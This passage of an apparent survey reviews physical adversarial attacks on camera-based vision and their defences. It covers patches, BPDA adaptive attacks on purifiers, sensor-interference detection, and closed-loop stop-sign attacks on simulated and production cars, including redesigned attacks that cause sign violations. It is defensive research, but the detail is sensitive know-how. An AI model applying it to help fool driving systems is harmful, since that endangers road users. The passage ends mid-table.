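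In photographs taken at angles over 45 degrees, the real patch succeeded in 0.2 per cent of those from under 1 metre but 66.9 per cent of those from 1 to 3 metres. This difference may arise because the two groups contain mostly different objects, in which case the table cannot isolate the effect of distance or angle.

The researchers then applied the method to 59 scenes of single objects and 28 driving scenes. They varied nine properties of the view, such as distance, camera angle and zoom, one at a time. They tested 91 values of each property and rendered three noisy versions of each value, for a total of 2,457 renders per scene. Targeted attacks worked best near the anchor view and weakened sharply away from it. Training with EOT widened the range of views where attacks worked, but almost all of the benefit came from geometric changes such as rotation and scaling. Patches trained only with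 simulated camera effects (downscaling and coarser colour values) hardly worked from most views.

This is weak evidence against modelling the camera. The test varied the viewpoint but not the lighting or sensor processing, so a patch trained to withstand changes in those conditions had little chance to show a benefit. The modelled camera effects were also simple and had little in common with a real ISP.

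### From digital to physical tests of aerial patches

In a June 2026 study, Woo and Lee compare digital and physical tests of patches that hide cars from an aerial detector. They optimised patches against YOLOv3 for three layouts: on the car's roof, in three strips around the car, and in two strips beside it. Each cell of the table gives the mean average precision (mAP), then the AORR, both as percentages. A strong attack has a low mAP and a high AORR. Without a patch, the mAP was 56.2 per cent.

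| Patch | On the roof | Around the car | Beside the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pattern | 20.0 / 29.1 | 27.3 / 20.7 | 39.7 / 15.7 |
| Trained without weather | 6.0 / 72.6 | 7.5 / 85.5 | 10.9 / 67.4 |
| Trained with simulated weather | 4.1 / 53.8 | 4.9 / 79.4 | 5.5 / 66.5 |

Woo and Lee conclude from the AORR that training patches with simulated rain, fog and snow does not improve them, but the patches trained with weather are stronger in all three layouts when measured by mAP. Both patterns held when the researchers also added weather to the test images. Woo and Lee prefer AORR because it measures what the patch was optimised to reduce, and they note that mAP also depends on thresholds and box positions. But someone relying on the detector would care more about missed cars than about lower confidence, so the paper's evidence on weather training is mixed.

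The physical results in Woo and Lee's table come from Du and colleagues, whom the table cites, and the scores and frame totals match exactly. Woo and Lee report that strips around the car work better in digital tests and roof patches work better in physical tests. This does not independently confirm the earlier finding, because the physical data are the same.

Du and colleagues had already observed the reversal with their own patches. In digital tests on the street scene, strips around the car lowered the detector's confidence by 81 per cent and a roof patch lowered it by 71 per cent. For the physical test, they divided the average confidence with the printed patch by the average without it, so a lower ratio means a stronger attack. For stationary cars in the sun, the roof patch had ratios of 0.25 on a grey car and 0.29 on a white one, close to the digital result. The strips had ratios of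 0.43 and 0.75, so they were far weaker than in the digital test. Woo and Lee suggest that a roof patch stays aligned with the car, while strips on the ground are more sensitive to viewpoint and placement. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison covers only two cars.

Results also varied between sites. In a car park, roof patches had ratios of 0.51 on the grey car and 0.75 on the white one, about two to two and a half times those on the street. Higher ratios mean a weaker attack, yet in the digital test the attack had been stronger in the car park. The drone over the car park flew at 60 metres, and the street camera was 40 metres up. Du and colleagues also trained a separate patch for each site and collected the training images with different cameras. Any of these differences could explain the weaker attack, so the results don't isolate the effect of the camera.

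### What an evaluation should report

To show that an attack works on unfamiliar cameras, researchers need to test it on held-out cameras, which were not used to train the pattern or choose its settings. They should report the results and number of trials for each camera so that readers can calculate the spread and the worst case.

Researchers should also report the exposure time, ISO, aperture, focal length, white balance mode and any processing they switched off. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, accuracy averaged over 27 manual exposure settings was 23 to 30 points lower than with automatic exposure. Researchers should report the distance to the object and the size of a print or screen just as carefully.

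Studies should report each camera's attack results alongside the network's accuracy without an attack, measured on that camera under the same conditions. Otherwise, a camera on which the network already makes many errors will look unusually vulnerable.

Testing a random pattern of the same size in the same place shows how much of an attack's effect comes from the adversarial design and how much from covering part of the object. The effect of the random pattern varies widely. In Wei and colleagues' 120 photographs, random noise never hid the person. In Bagley and colleagues' digital tests, it lowered AP from 100 to 92 for YOLOv2 and to 78 for DETR. In Du and colleagues' digital car park test, a random roof patch reduced the detector's confidence by 51 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for the optimised patch. Their physical tests had no random patch, so it is unclear how much of the effect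 in those tests came from covering the roof.

Researchers should repeat the test in separate sessions, preferably on different days, and report the counts for each session, including failures. Bagley and colleagues tested their patches physically against detectors that the patches had not been trained on, but left out the figures because the results "were not good enough to be reported".

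## Which defences hold against an attacker who knows the camera pipeline?

Most published defences lose much of their reported strength against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and includes it in the optimisation. An image-cleaning step can stop almost every attack made for the network alone and still fail against a simple adaptive one. The defences with the best records so far are either slow, like purification with large generative models, or narrow, like a sensor check that detects only electromagnetic interference.

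### Back to RAW and out again

Zhang and colleagues made the main attempt to use the imaging pipeline as a defence. Their method takes the camera's finished picture, estimates a RAW image that could have produced it, and processes that RAW image into a new picture, with the aim of removing any adversarial pattern. The classifier or detector that receives the new picture needs no retraining.

A small neural network, F, turns the picture I′ into a RAW image. Two ISPs then process the result side by side. G is a neural network that works at five scales, so that local steps such as denoising can take account of overall brightness and colour. S is a conventional software ISP with demosaicing, white balance, colour and contrast steps. The defence blends their outputs:

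I = ω · G(F(I′)) + (1 − ω) · S(F(I′)), with ω = 0.7

F and G learned from 20,000 pairs of RAW and finished images, captured with a Huawei phone and a Canon camera. F was also trained to produce the same clean RAW image from copies of the finished images with random noise added, which taught it to ignore slight disturbances.

The table shows accuracy on ImageNet with ResNet-101. The PGD attacks had a bound of 4/255 and targeted the classifier alone. BPDA, explained below, is an attack on defences that provide no gradients.

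| Defence | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 21.74% | 0.08% |
| Random resizing and padding | 27.75% | 2.66% |
| Pixel deflection | 34.86% | 1.87% |
| Total variance minimisation (smoothing) | 44.35% | 6.39% |
| ComDefend (learned compression) | 48.38% | 0.03% |
| HGD (learned denoising) | 50.05% | 0.03% |
| RAW defence | 66.17% | 38.85% |

The PGD column partly measures how fragile the attacks are. Behind the RAW defence, accuracy was 66.17 per cent under PGD but 58.85 per cent under the fast gradient sign method at the same bound, although PGD is the stronger attack on an undefended network. Kurakin and colleagues saw a similar reversal when they photographed printed adversarial images.

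Accuracy under PGD was 64.12 per cent when F and G were trained on a second set of real RAW images, but only 47.29 per cent when they were trained on synthetic ones, made by rearranging ordinary pictures into a Bayer pattern and adding noise. Accuracy also fell when F mapped the picture only part of the way back to RAW. It was 59.83 per cent when F stopped at a demosaiced image and 50.91 per cent when it stopped at one that had already passed through the tone curve. Zhang and colleagues conclude that real sensor readings carry traces of noise and optics that help the defence reconstruct a natural image. These comparisons used only attacks designed without taking the defence into account, so they don't show that real RAW data help against an adaptive attacker.

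Their object detection results have the same limit. On Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, Faster R-CNN reached a mean average precision under PGD of 60.23 with the RAW defence and 47.22 with the best rival defence.

### Attacking through a step without gradients

In each optimisation step of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the attacker first runs the image through the real defence and the network to measure the loss. The attacker then replaces the defence with a differentiable stand-in to work out how to change the image. The simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged.

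Suppose a defence rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 20, so a pixel value of 105 becomes 100. The rounding has a derivative of zero there, so ordinary PGD leaves the pixel unchanged. The network's own gradient is positive, meaning that a brighter pixel would raise the loss, and BPDA passes this gradient straight back to the image. Three steps of 2 levels bring the pixel to 111, which the defence rounds to 120, so a change of 6 levels in the image changes the network's input by 20.

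Xu and colleagues' shortcut for printed attacks applies the same method to a camera instead of a defence. The stand-in can also be a neural network trained to imitate the defence, much like the proxy ISPs that Phan and colleagues used against hardware.

BPDA overturned an influential early result. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), Guo, Rana and colleagues tested defences such as total variance minimisation and image quilting, which rebuilds an image from small pieces of clean images. They attributed these defences' strength to being random and having no derivative. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) combined BPDA with EOT, which averages out the randomness, and cut accuracy with the strongest defence from over 60 per cent to zero.

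### How much of the RAW result would survive?

Zhang and colleagues added S to the RAW defence to block gradients. F and G are neural networks, so an attacker who has their weights can differentiate through both, but S is not differentiable. S contributes little to the cleaning. Against the fast gradient sign method at 2/255, the full defence kept 66.02 per cent accuracy and the version with G alone kept 65.39 per cent.

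Phan and colleagues had already shown, by attacking hardware ISPs, that a missing derivative is weak protection. S is a sequence of ordinary software steps, so an attacker could imitate it or rewrite it in differentiable form more easily than a hardware ISP.

The BPDA test may also have been weak. It left total variance minimisation with 6.39 per cent accuracy, whereas the original attack reduced the strongest of Guo and colleagues' defences to zero, though with a different network and bound. The main paper doesn't describe the stand-in this test used, and a poor stand-in makes a defence look stronger than it is. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) gives the example of BaRT, a defence that applies a barrage of random changes to each image. BaRT had reported robust accuracy 24 times that of adversarial training, but it had been tested with approximate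 gradients, which proved ineffective. An attack with exact gradients showed it to be much less robust than reported.

Zhang and colleagues also changed their defence slightly at inference for the BPDA test, so the figures of 66.17 and 38.85 per cent come from different versions of the system. The 38.85 per cent is best treated as an upper limit. The RAW defence did far better than the other defences under this attack, but the comparison is fair only if BPDA's differentiable stand-in suited all of them equally well.

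Nobody appears to have published a stronger adaptive attack on it. A good test would use exact gradients for F and G and a trained proxy for S, and would run until more steps stopped improving the attack. It should also include patches, since all the published attacks were faint changes to digital files.

### Compression under adaptive attack

Work on learned compression shows how much the choice of gradient matters. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compressed and decompressed ImageNet pictures before classifying them with a ResNet-50. They compared methods that reproduce the original pixels as closely as possible with methods that also aim for realism, so that the output looks like a natural photograph even if some detail is invented. The table shows accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack with a bound of 4/255.

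| Compression method | No attack | Gradients through the defence | BPDA, identity | BPDA, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 78.84% | 10.94% | 0.98% |
| HiFiC, the realistic counterpart of Hyperprior | 61.53% | 11.83% | 44.65% | 24.04% |
| JPEG | 70.30% | 8.72% | 18.70% | 5.19% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 16.30% | 39.36% | 28.96% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 35.88% | 56.36% | 47.62% |

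An attack that used a trained stand-in for Hyperprior brought accuracy below 1 per cent. An earlier attack that used Hyperprior's own gradients had not lowered accuracy at all. Räber and colleagues got almost the same result when they replaced those gradients with random numbers, so the gradients had carried no useful information.

Against high-realism CRDR, by contrast, the attack through its real gradients was stronger than either version of BPDA, which suggests that its robustness does not come mainly from hidden gradients. Räber and colleagues think the invented detail covers up the adversarial pattern and keeps the picture close to what the classifier saw in training.

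Ten attack steps were too few to measure this robustness, however. In a test on 5,000 images, accuracy with high-realism CRDR fell from 36.10 per cent after 10 steps to 20.84 after 100 and 19.22 after 400. The levelling off suggests that some of the resistance is real, at least to this kind of attack. At a perturbation bound of 16/255, accuracy was almost zero.

CRDR also has drawbacks when nobody is attacking. Accuracy on unaltered images was 17 points lower than with Hyperprior, and processing took about four times as long as classification alone. Putting CRDR in front of eleven classifiers that already had defensive training made all of them less accurate. Invented detail is also a risk for a camera that has to read a distant sign, because it may not match what is on the sign.

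### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion purifier adds noise to an image, then removes the noise with a model trained to generate images. The added noise drowns out a faint adversarial pattern, and the model fills in plausible content.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, attacked eight purifiers, five of them based on diffusion, without using any of the eight to build the attack. They optimised each pattern through one small diffusion purifier of their own, averaging over its random noise as EOT does. The attacker knew the ResNet-50 classifier behind the purifiers. At a bound of 4/255, the attack success rate ranged from 58.0 to 96.2 per cent across the eight purifiers. The average was 79.5 per cent, slightly below the paper's headline figure of 80.4, which includes the undefended classifier.

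Against DiffPure, a well-known diffusion purifier, an attack made for the classifier alone succeeded in 6.0 per cent of cases, BPDA with the identity function in 15.8 per cent and the new attack in 63.6 per cent. Wang and colleagues explain that the identity function approximates a diffusion purifier poorly because the purifier alters a picture's structure even when there is nothing to remove, whereas simple filters and JPEG leave most of the picture unchanged. A defence that rebuilds the picture from RAW could also alter its structure, in which case a test using the identity function would have made the defence look stronger than it is.

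The surrogate has to resemble the target. Attacks built through a simple averaging filter succeeded against DiffPure only 7.4 per cent of the time.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent that picks one of five products on a simulated shopping page. The attacker altered one product photo, by up to 64 levels out of 255, to make the agent choose that product. The table shows how often the agent still chose correctly on 60 pages.

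| Defence | Attacker unaware of the defence | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Diffusion purifier DC-4 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4 with stronger noise | 89.2% | 80.8% |

Under adaptive attack, JPEG lost most of its benefit, while the purifier with stronger noise lost little. Lin and colleagues point out that the purifiers' adaptive figures are upper limits, because the attacker had to estimate gradients through fresh noise at every step. With 60 pages, the 95 per cent interval for DC-4's adaptive result runs from 45 to 70 per cent.

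These images never passed through a camera, and purification would be slow for a camera system that has to react quickly. DC-4 took about a second to purify one 960 by 540 page on a data-centre graphics processor, while a typical camera delivers 30 frames in that time. Shrinking the image to the diffusion model's own resolution lowered accuracy on questions about text in photographs by almost 36 percentage points. At full resolution, accuracy fell by 4 points, but this required a vote over 20 purified copies of each photograph.

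### Retraining the detector on the patch

Patches pose a different problem because their strong edges survive most cleaning. Wei and colleagues tested three kinds of defence against CAP, their patch for hiding people. These included SAC, a network that finds patches and removes them from the picture, and adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled attacked images to the detector's training data. They tried adversarial training with CAP and with each of the two reduced versions from their ablation.

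| Defence | AP without a patch | AP with CAP | CAP's success in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 37.7 | 95.8% |
| JPEG compression | 84.7 | 36.8 | 93.3% |
| SAC | 85.0 | 46.0 | 95.8% |
| Training on the patch made without an ISP model | 84.1 | 94.3 | 1.7% |
| Training on the patch made with random ISP settings | 84.0 | 92.8 | 10.8% |
| Training on CAP | 84.6 | 96.3 | 0.0% |

JPEG compression failed, and SAC helped only in digital images. Adversarial training cut CAP's physical success rate from 95.8 per cent to zero and lowered AP on people without patches by less than half a point.

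In the middle column, the detector trained on CAP did better on people with the patch (96.3) than on people without it (84.6). Merely learning to ignore the patch should not have made the first figure higher than the second. The detector probably learned to treat the patch as a sign of a person, because the patch always appeared on one in the training images. A patch that looked different would not help the detector in this way. The detector might also mistake the original patch for a person if it were hung on a wall.

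Wei and colleagues call the defence transferable because training on one of the three patches also worked against the other two. But they made all three with closely related methods and optimised them against the same original detector. An attacker who knew about the retraining would optimise a patch against the retrained detector, and the main paper reports no such patch.

Such a patch would probably succeed more than zero per cent of the time, but only testing can show how much more. Wang and colleagues attacked four adversarially trained classifiers using each network's own gradients. Ten steps of PGD at 4/255 fooled them 14 to 42 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50. Attacks made for one of these classifiers fooled the others only 5.8 per cent of the time on average, so adversarial training offers real protection to a network whose weights stay secret.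 However, a patch can change its pixels by far more than 4 levels out of 255.

Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training generates new attacks against the current network throughout training, which is closer to what a defender would need here. Zhang and colleagues report that it takes 3 to 30 times as much computation as ordinary training and that the resulting network generalises poorly to unfamiliar types of attack. Testing CAP's case would require freezing the retrained detector, running the patch optimisation against it and photographing the new print with the same six cameras.

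### Black pixels as an alarm

Some attacks leave traces in the sensor that no processing of the finished picture would reveal. Many image sensors have a few columns of pixels, hidden under an opaque cover, that the camera uses to measure its black level. Light from the scene cannot reach these pixels, but electromagnetic interference can affect them because the sensor reads them out along with the rest of each row.

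*Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* uses these optically black pixels to detect attacks. The standard deviation of their readings averaged 1.5 units without interference and 40.4 under attack. The method flags a frame as attacked if the standard deviation exceeds a threshold set for that sensor. With thresholds at which false alarms and missed attacks were equally common, error rates on four sensors ranged from 0.9 to 4.2 per cent. The check took about 0.14 milliseconds per frame on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer. It also responded to signals so weak that the stripes they caused in the picture were barely noticeable.

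The paper gives a formula for an attacker's chance of escaping notice. If interference raises the black pixels by δ, the alarm threshold is θ and N is the cumulative distribution of the sensor's noise, the chance of altering r rows without an alarm is

N(θ − δ)^r

An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of escaping notice in each row would have a 0.7 per cent chance of escaping notice across 500 rows. Checking many rows also makes false alarms more likely. If ordinary noise stays below the threshold in 99.9 per cent of rows, a frame of 1,944 rows still has an 86 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, so a row-by-row threshold has to be very high.

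A similar calculation over time is less convincing. The researchers raise a miss rate of 2.7 per cent to the 30th power and conclude that an attacker has practically no chance of going unnoticed for a second of video. This assumes that misses are independent between frames, but a signal that escapes notice in one frame will probably do so in the next. At a false alarm rate of 2.7 per cent and 30 frames per second, there would also be almost one false alarm a second, and the paper suggests a majority vote over several frames to suppress them.

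The method needs no extra hardware, but it needs the manufacturer's cooperation, because most commercial sensors don't give users access to the black pixels. The researchers had to imitate them by covering ordinary pixels with opaque material. They tested a signal that was not designed to avoid the black columns, with the antenna at most 20 centimetres away. They did not test CCD sensors, where a row-by-row check may not work.

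The alarm also doesn't repair the image, and it will miss every attack that uses light, because the black pixels are shielded from light.

Shielding may not be enough. The paper warns that equipment meeting electromagnetic compatibility standards has proved vulnerable in earlier studies, because those standards address accidental interference. A duplicate sensor for comparison would be expensive and hard to match, since small wiring differences between the two could trigger false alarms.

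### Shutters, exposure times and clean glass

A global shutter removes the stripes that flickering light causes, but it is less common in cheaper sensors and does nothing against patches or interference.

A longer exposure weakens the stripes on any camera but adds motion blur. With the camera from the GhostStripe tests, a car turning at 10 degrees per second would blur the picture by about 0.7 pixels at an exposure of 1/1000 of a second and 2.8 pixels at 1/250, the exposure at which the attack could no longer produce a chosen class. A sign 75 centimetres tall spans only 30 pixels at 100 metres, so the longer exposure would blur it by almost a tenth of its size. In bright daylight the camera would also need a darker filter or a smaller aperture to avoid saturation.

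Starting each frame at a slightly random moment would lose less light and sharpness. It should break the synchronisation that lets GhostStripe cause the same wrong answer from frame to frame, but it probably wouldn't stop the errors, since the older method without timing control still caused a wrong answer in more than half the frames. An attacker with a sensor on the camera's power wire might also be able to follow the random timing. Irregular frame timing would also make it harder to track objects and synchronise several cameras.

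*SoK* demonstrates on a test bench that high dynamic range imaging reduces the effect of blinding a camera with strong light. But if the camera achieves this range by merging successive exposures, it is vulnerable to Domeke and colleagues' pulsed light. Single-exposure sensors avoid this trade-off.

Inspecting the lens is the obvious defence against stickers and scratches, but there seem to be no published tests of it. Software could find a sticker's fixed blotches by averaging many frames, but this would miss the moving streak from a scratch like the one He and colleagues engraved. A mechanic could shine a lamp at the lens from several angles, or compare the camera's night-time pictures with those from a clean camera. Both methods take labour and don't protect the camera between inspections.

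### Using unlike cameras together

The case for mixing cameras rests on Phan and colleagues' camera-specific attacks, which are designed to fool one ISP but not others. If two cameras with different ISPs watch the same scene, such an attack produces conflicting results, and the system can raise an alarm. Even attacks that were not designed to spare other ISPs transferred to them only a third of the time on average.

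An attacker who knew about both cameras would optimise for both at once. In Phan and colleagues' formula, this means replacing the terms that protect the second camera with terms that attack it. They did not report how often a single faint pattern can fool several ISPs together. That rate would be the best measure of this defence, and they could have measured it with their equipment.

Patches are harder to defend against by mixing cameras. In Wei and colleagues' tests with six cameras, the detector found the person carrying CAP in only 5 of 120 photographs. Suppose a system combined all six cameras and accepted a detection from any of them. If each camera photographed the same 20 scenes, CAP would still have hidden the person in at least 15. The older AdvPatch would have failed every time, because the detector always found the person carrying it in the iPhone's photographs. Mixing cameras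 therefore helps against patches that depend on the camera, but CAP was designed to work across cameras. *SoK* also lists printed attacks that work against multi-camera systems.

Switching at random between several ISPs inside one camera would be a cheaper way to add diversity. Wang and colleagues warn that random switching between defences fails when the defences share weaknesses, as their eight purifiers did. ISPs seem to share fewer weaknesses, since attacks transfer poorly between them. But an attacker who knew which ISPs were in use could average over them with EOT, just as for random changes of angle or light.

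Using different types of camera causes some false alarms, because the classifier sometimes gives different results for their images of the same ordinary scene. Retraining the classifier on images from every camera, as Phan and colleagues did, should reduce these false alarms. In a stereo pair, cameras that render detail differently would also make the two images harder to match.

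## What do these attacks mean for self-driving cars?

An attack on a camera network endangers a car only if it causes an error that survives the driving system's later checks in time to affect steering or braking. Most stop-sign attacks have failed to do this, both in a simulated car and in production cars. Driving systems that turn camera images almost directly into steering have proved more vulnerable, though mainly in tests with simulators and model-sized cars.

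### From one frame to the brakes

A conventional self-driving system works in stages. A detector draws boxes around the objects in each camera frame, and a tracker links those boxes from frame to frame. Sensor fusion combines the tracked boxes with measurements from lidar (a laser scanner) or radar. A planner then decides what the car should do, and a controller turns the decision into steering and braking. The car's movement changes the next frame, so an early error can correct itself or grow. Tests that include this feedback are called closed-loop.

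The tracker removes many brief errors because it typically starts to follow an object only after H detections in a row and drops it only after R misses in a row. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) uses three pairs of values from existing systems: H = 4 and R = 6 in Baidu's Apollo; H = 3 and R = 5 in Autoware, an open-source driving system; and H = 4 and R = 40 in a tracker from a research paper.

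Fusing camera and lidar data helps more with some objects than others, because lidar can confirm that a car or a person is in the road but reveals little about what is printed on a sign. Attackers can also target the fusion itself. Gupta and Passerone describe the frustum attack, which adds false lidar readings that agree with the camera image, so comparing the two sensors doesn't expose the attack. Its designers tested it on five models that combine cameras and lidar.

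### How many wrong frames does an attack need?

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 35 mph (56 km/h) with a camera recording 20 frames per second. The car travels 0.78 metres per frame. If it brakes hard, at 6 m/s², its stopping distance is v²/2a = 15.65²/12, or about 20.4 metres. Ignoring processing delays, the tracker must be tracking the sign by the time the car is that far from the stop line.

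If the tracker is already following the sign, Apollo's rule removes it only after the detector misses it six times in a row. This takes 0.3 seconds, during which the car travels 4.7 metres. For the attack to work, the six misses must be complete before the car is 20.4 metres from the line, and the detector must not then find the sign four times in a row before the car reaches that point. Under the 40-frame rule, the misses would have to last two seconds and begin about 52 metres from the line.

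An attack that hides the sign from the start only has to prevent the first run of four detections. The table shows how many frames the attack must cover if the detector can first recognise a clean sign at 45 metres.

| Speed | Distance per frame | Frames before the last braking point, at 6 m/s² | Frames before the last braking point, at 3.4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 0.56 m | 62 | 48 |
| 30 mph | 0.67 m | 45 | 28 |
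| 35 mph | 0.78 m | 31 | 12 |

Higher speed and gentler braking both help the attacker, because the car has to start braking farther from the sign.

Hiding the sign in more frames disproportionately reduces the chance of four detections in a row. In the case with 31 frames, an attack that hides the sign in a random half of them still leaves four detections in a row in about 65 per cent of approaches. When the attack hides it in 90 per cent of frames, this falls to about one approach in 400. The figures on a road would differ because light and viewing angle change slowly, so real misses tend to cluster.

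Creating a false object takes less. Four false detections in a row, or 0.2 seconds, are enough for Apollo's tracker to start following it.

### Stop signs in a simulated car

Wang and colleagues tested whether published stop-sign attacks would make a car run the sign. They printed full-size signs from three attacks and filmed them from the roadside approach at distances from 45 to 4 metres. They measured how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance bands. They then simulated drives at 25, 30 and 35 mph, dropping detections to match those rates and using a tracker, Apollo's planner and standard controllers to drive the car.

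The attacks hid the sign from the detector in 5 to 71 per cent of frames on average, depending on the model, but the car never ran the sign.

The 71 per cent figure is for YOLOv2, and it greatly overstates the attack's effect. It is an average over all nine distance bands, including those beyond 20 metres, where YOLOv2 could not detect even the clean sign. Averaged the same way, YOLOv2 missed the clean sign 66 per cent of the time, so the attack added only about 5 percentage points. Another attack failed because it was weak at the distance where the car had to detect the sign to stop in time. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and between 15 and 20 metres YOLOv3 still detected the attacked sign in 90 per cent of frames.

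The absence of violations also depends on how hard the car can brake. In a further test at 35 mph, an unmodified attack on YOLOv5 caused no violations when the car could brake at 6 m/s². At 3.4 m/s², it caused violations in 20 per cent of runs with Apollo's tracking rule and 50 per cent with Autoware's. The simulator also dropped each detection independently, which makes many misses in a row rarer than they would be if misses clustered.

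Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the car. A sign of width L at distance D appears s = Lf/D pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels. At a constant speed v and frame rate η, the number of frames per pixel of apparent size is

dF/ds = η · L · f / (v · s²)

A car therefore records about four times as many frames in which the sign is about 20 pixels wide as frames in which it is about 40. Earlier attacks used EOT with all sizes equally likely. The new version sampled sizes in proportion to 1/s², where s is the sign's width in pixels. It also left out distances at which the detector could not find the sign or the car could no longer stop.

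| Attack and detector | Speed | Runs with a violation: original / redesigned | Sign hidden at the distances that matter: original / redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% / 100% | 33.1% / 84.6% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% / 40% | 33.8% / 65.6% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% / 100% | 33.8% / 65.6% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% / 10% | 26.6% / 57.4% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% / 80% | 26.6% / 57.4% |
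| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% / 100% | 26.6% / 57.4% |

Each violation rate comes from ten runs, and the 10 per cent result needed an extra smoothing term in the optimisation. Violation rates rose by about 70 percentage points on average, so the original attacks failed more because of how researchers had designed them than because of any general protection in the car.

Pedestrians were at greater risk than the stop-sign results suggest. An existing adversarial T-shirt pattern led to a collision in 47 per cent of simulated runs, and a redesigned version did so in 82 per cent. For this test the researchers pasted the pattern into real video instead of printing it, so the results do not show whether it would still work when filmed by a camera.

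### Production cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, several members of the same team later tested stop-sign and speed-limit attacks on real cars. They used four car models from 2023 and 2024, each from one of the fifteen best-selling US brands, and had agreed with the manufacturers not to identify the models exactly. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, so there were five functions to attack.

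The researchers did not know the networks in the cars, so they built three published attacks against two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and hoped the patterns would transfer to the cars. This gave 30 combinations of attack, detector and car function.

Two of the 30 combinations succeeded in all three runs, and the rest failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6 per cent in the original papers. Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from the same car, but neither hid the speed limit sign from it. The transfer rates in the original papers poorly predicted which attacks would work. RP2, with a reported rate of 18.9 per cent, produced one of the successes, while FTE, with 89.8 per cent, produced none.

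The tests took place in a rooftop car park at 5 mph. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with about 3 seconds at 35 mph. The slower car has far more chances to recognise the sign, so the attacks might work better at road speeds.

The researchers suspected that a major reason for the failures was that three of the four cars kept signs in memory. They detected this by showing a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hiding it for up to a minute and then driving past the spot.

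But memory cannot explain the whole result. The car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the one function that failed was in a car with memory. A simpler explanation for many of the failed attacks is that the patterns did not fool the cars' networks in the first place.

An earlier experiment was more successful. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, drove a production car past altered speed-limit signs at 30 to 70 km/h and recorded the output of its sign-recognition system. About 40 per cent of the signs fooled the system, usually on almost every lap. They too had no access to the car's network.

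The researchers selected those signs from about 1,500 candidates. They showed the candidates on a television, photographed them from several angles and kept about 100 that fooled a second classifier in over 90 per cent of views. They then chose by hand which ones to print. Their aim was also different, since they wanted the car to misread the sign. They counted it as a failure if the car ignored the sign, but as a success if the recognition system froze for about a minute.

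Other camera functions have proved vulnerable too. Morgulis and colleagues describe how Tencent's Keen Security Lab triggered a Tesla's automatic wipers by displaying noise on a screen in front of the car. The lab also found that stickers on the road could create a false lane, although it had not yet shown this in real driving conditions. All these attacks on production cars were demonstrations by researchers. A malicious attack could be hard to recognise afterwards, because missing a single sign looks like an ordinary fault.

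### Measuring attacks on a car that remembers

To estimate the effect of memory without buying cars, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* introduces two measures. Let d be the distance over which the network can recognise the sign, v the car's speed and t the shortest time in which it can memorise a sign. The car then has d/(vt) chances to memorise it. If the researchers measure the attack in n distance bands and f_i is its success rate in band i, the measures are

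SysHA = Π_i f_i^( d/(nvt) )

SysAA = 1 − Π_i (1 − f_i)^( d/(nvt) )

SysHA applies to attacks that hide a real sign, which must succeed at every chance the car has to detect it, while SysAA applies to attacks that make a false sign appear, which need to succeed only once. Over a distance of 30 metres, a car travelling at 15 metres per second with a memorising time of 0.4 seconds has five chances. An attack that works half the time in every band would therefore hide a real sign in 0.5⁵, or 3 per cent, of approaches. With the same success rate, a false sign would appear in 97 per cent of approaches.

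The table shows SysHA for stop-sign attacks, averaged over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and memorising times of up to one second. The transfer results are averaged over six detectors.

| Attack | Known network: frames hidden / SysHA | Transfer: frames hidden / SysHA |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% / 6.6% | 42.6% / 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% / 45.1% | 38.9% / 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% / 5.2% | 35.7% / 11.0% |

RP2 and FTE appear stronger on SysHA against unknown networks than against the ones they were made for, because SysHA multiplies results across distance bands and one low result can greatly reduce the score. For example, FTE hid the sign from its own network in only 3 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres. SIB's false signs had a SysAA of 88 per cent on the known network and 64 per cent on the others.

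The formulas treat the chances as independent. If an attack works throughout some approaches and fails throughout others, SysHA makes it look weaker than it is. GhostStripe's synchronised stripes are meant to produce this kind of persistent error.

### Agents that steer from images

Some newer systems use a single network, called an end-to-end agent, instead of a separate detector and tracker. The network takes in sensor data and outputs a path or steering commands. It has no rule that requires several detections in a row, so one bad frame can affect the steering directly.

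In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked two such agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. They disturbed the camera images but not the other sensors' data. One attack imitated the blur that sound waves can cause by disturbing a camera's image stabiliser, and another imitated electromagnetic interference. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence. For example, each collision with another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, so four collisions reduce a score of 100 to 12.96.

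| Attack on the cameras | Frames attacked | Transfuser's score | Interfuser's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 | 74.2 |
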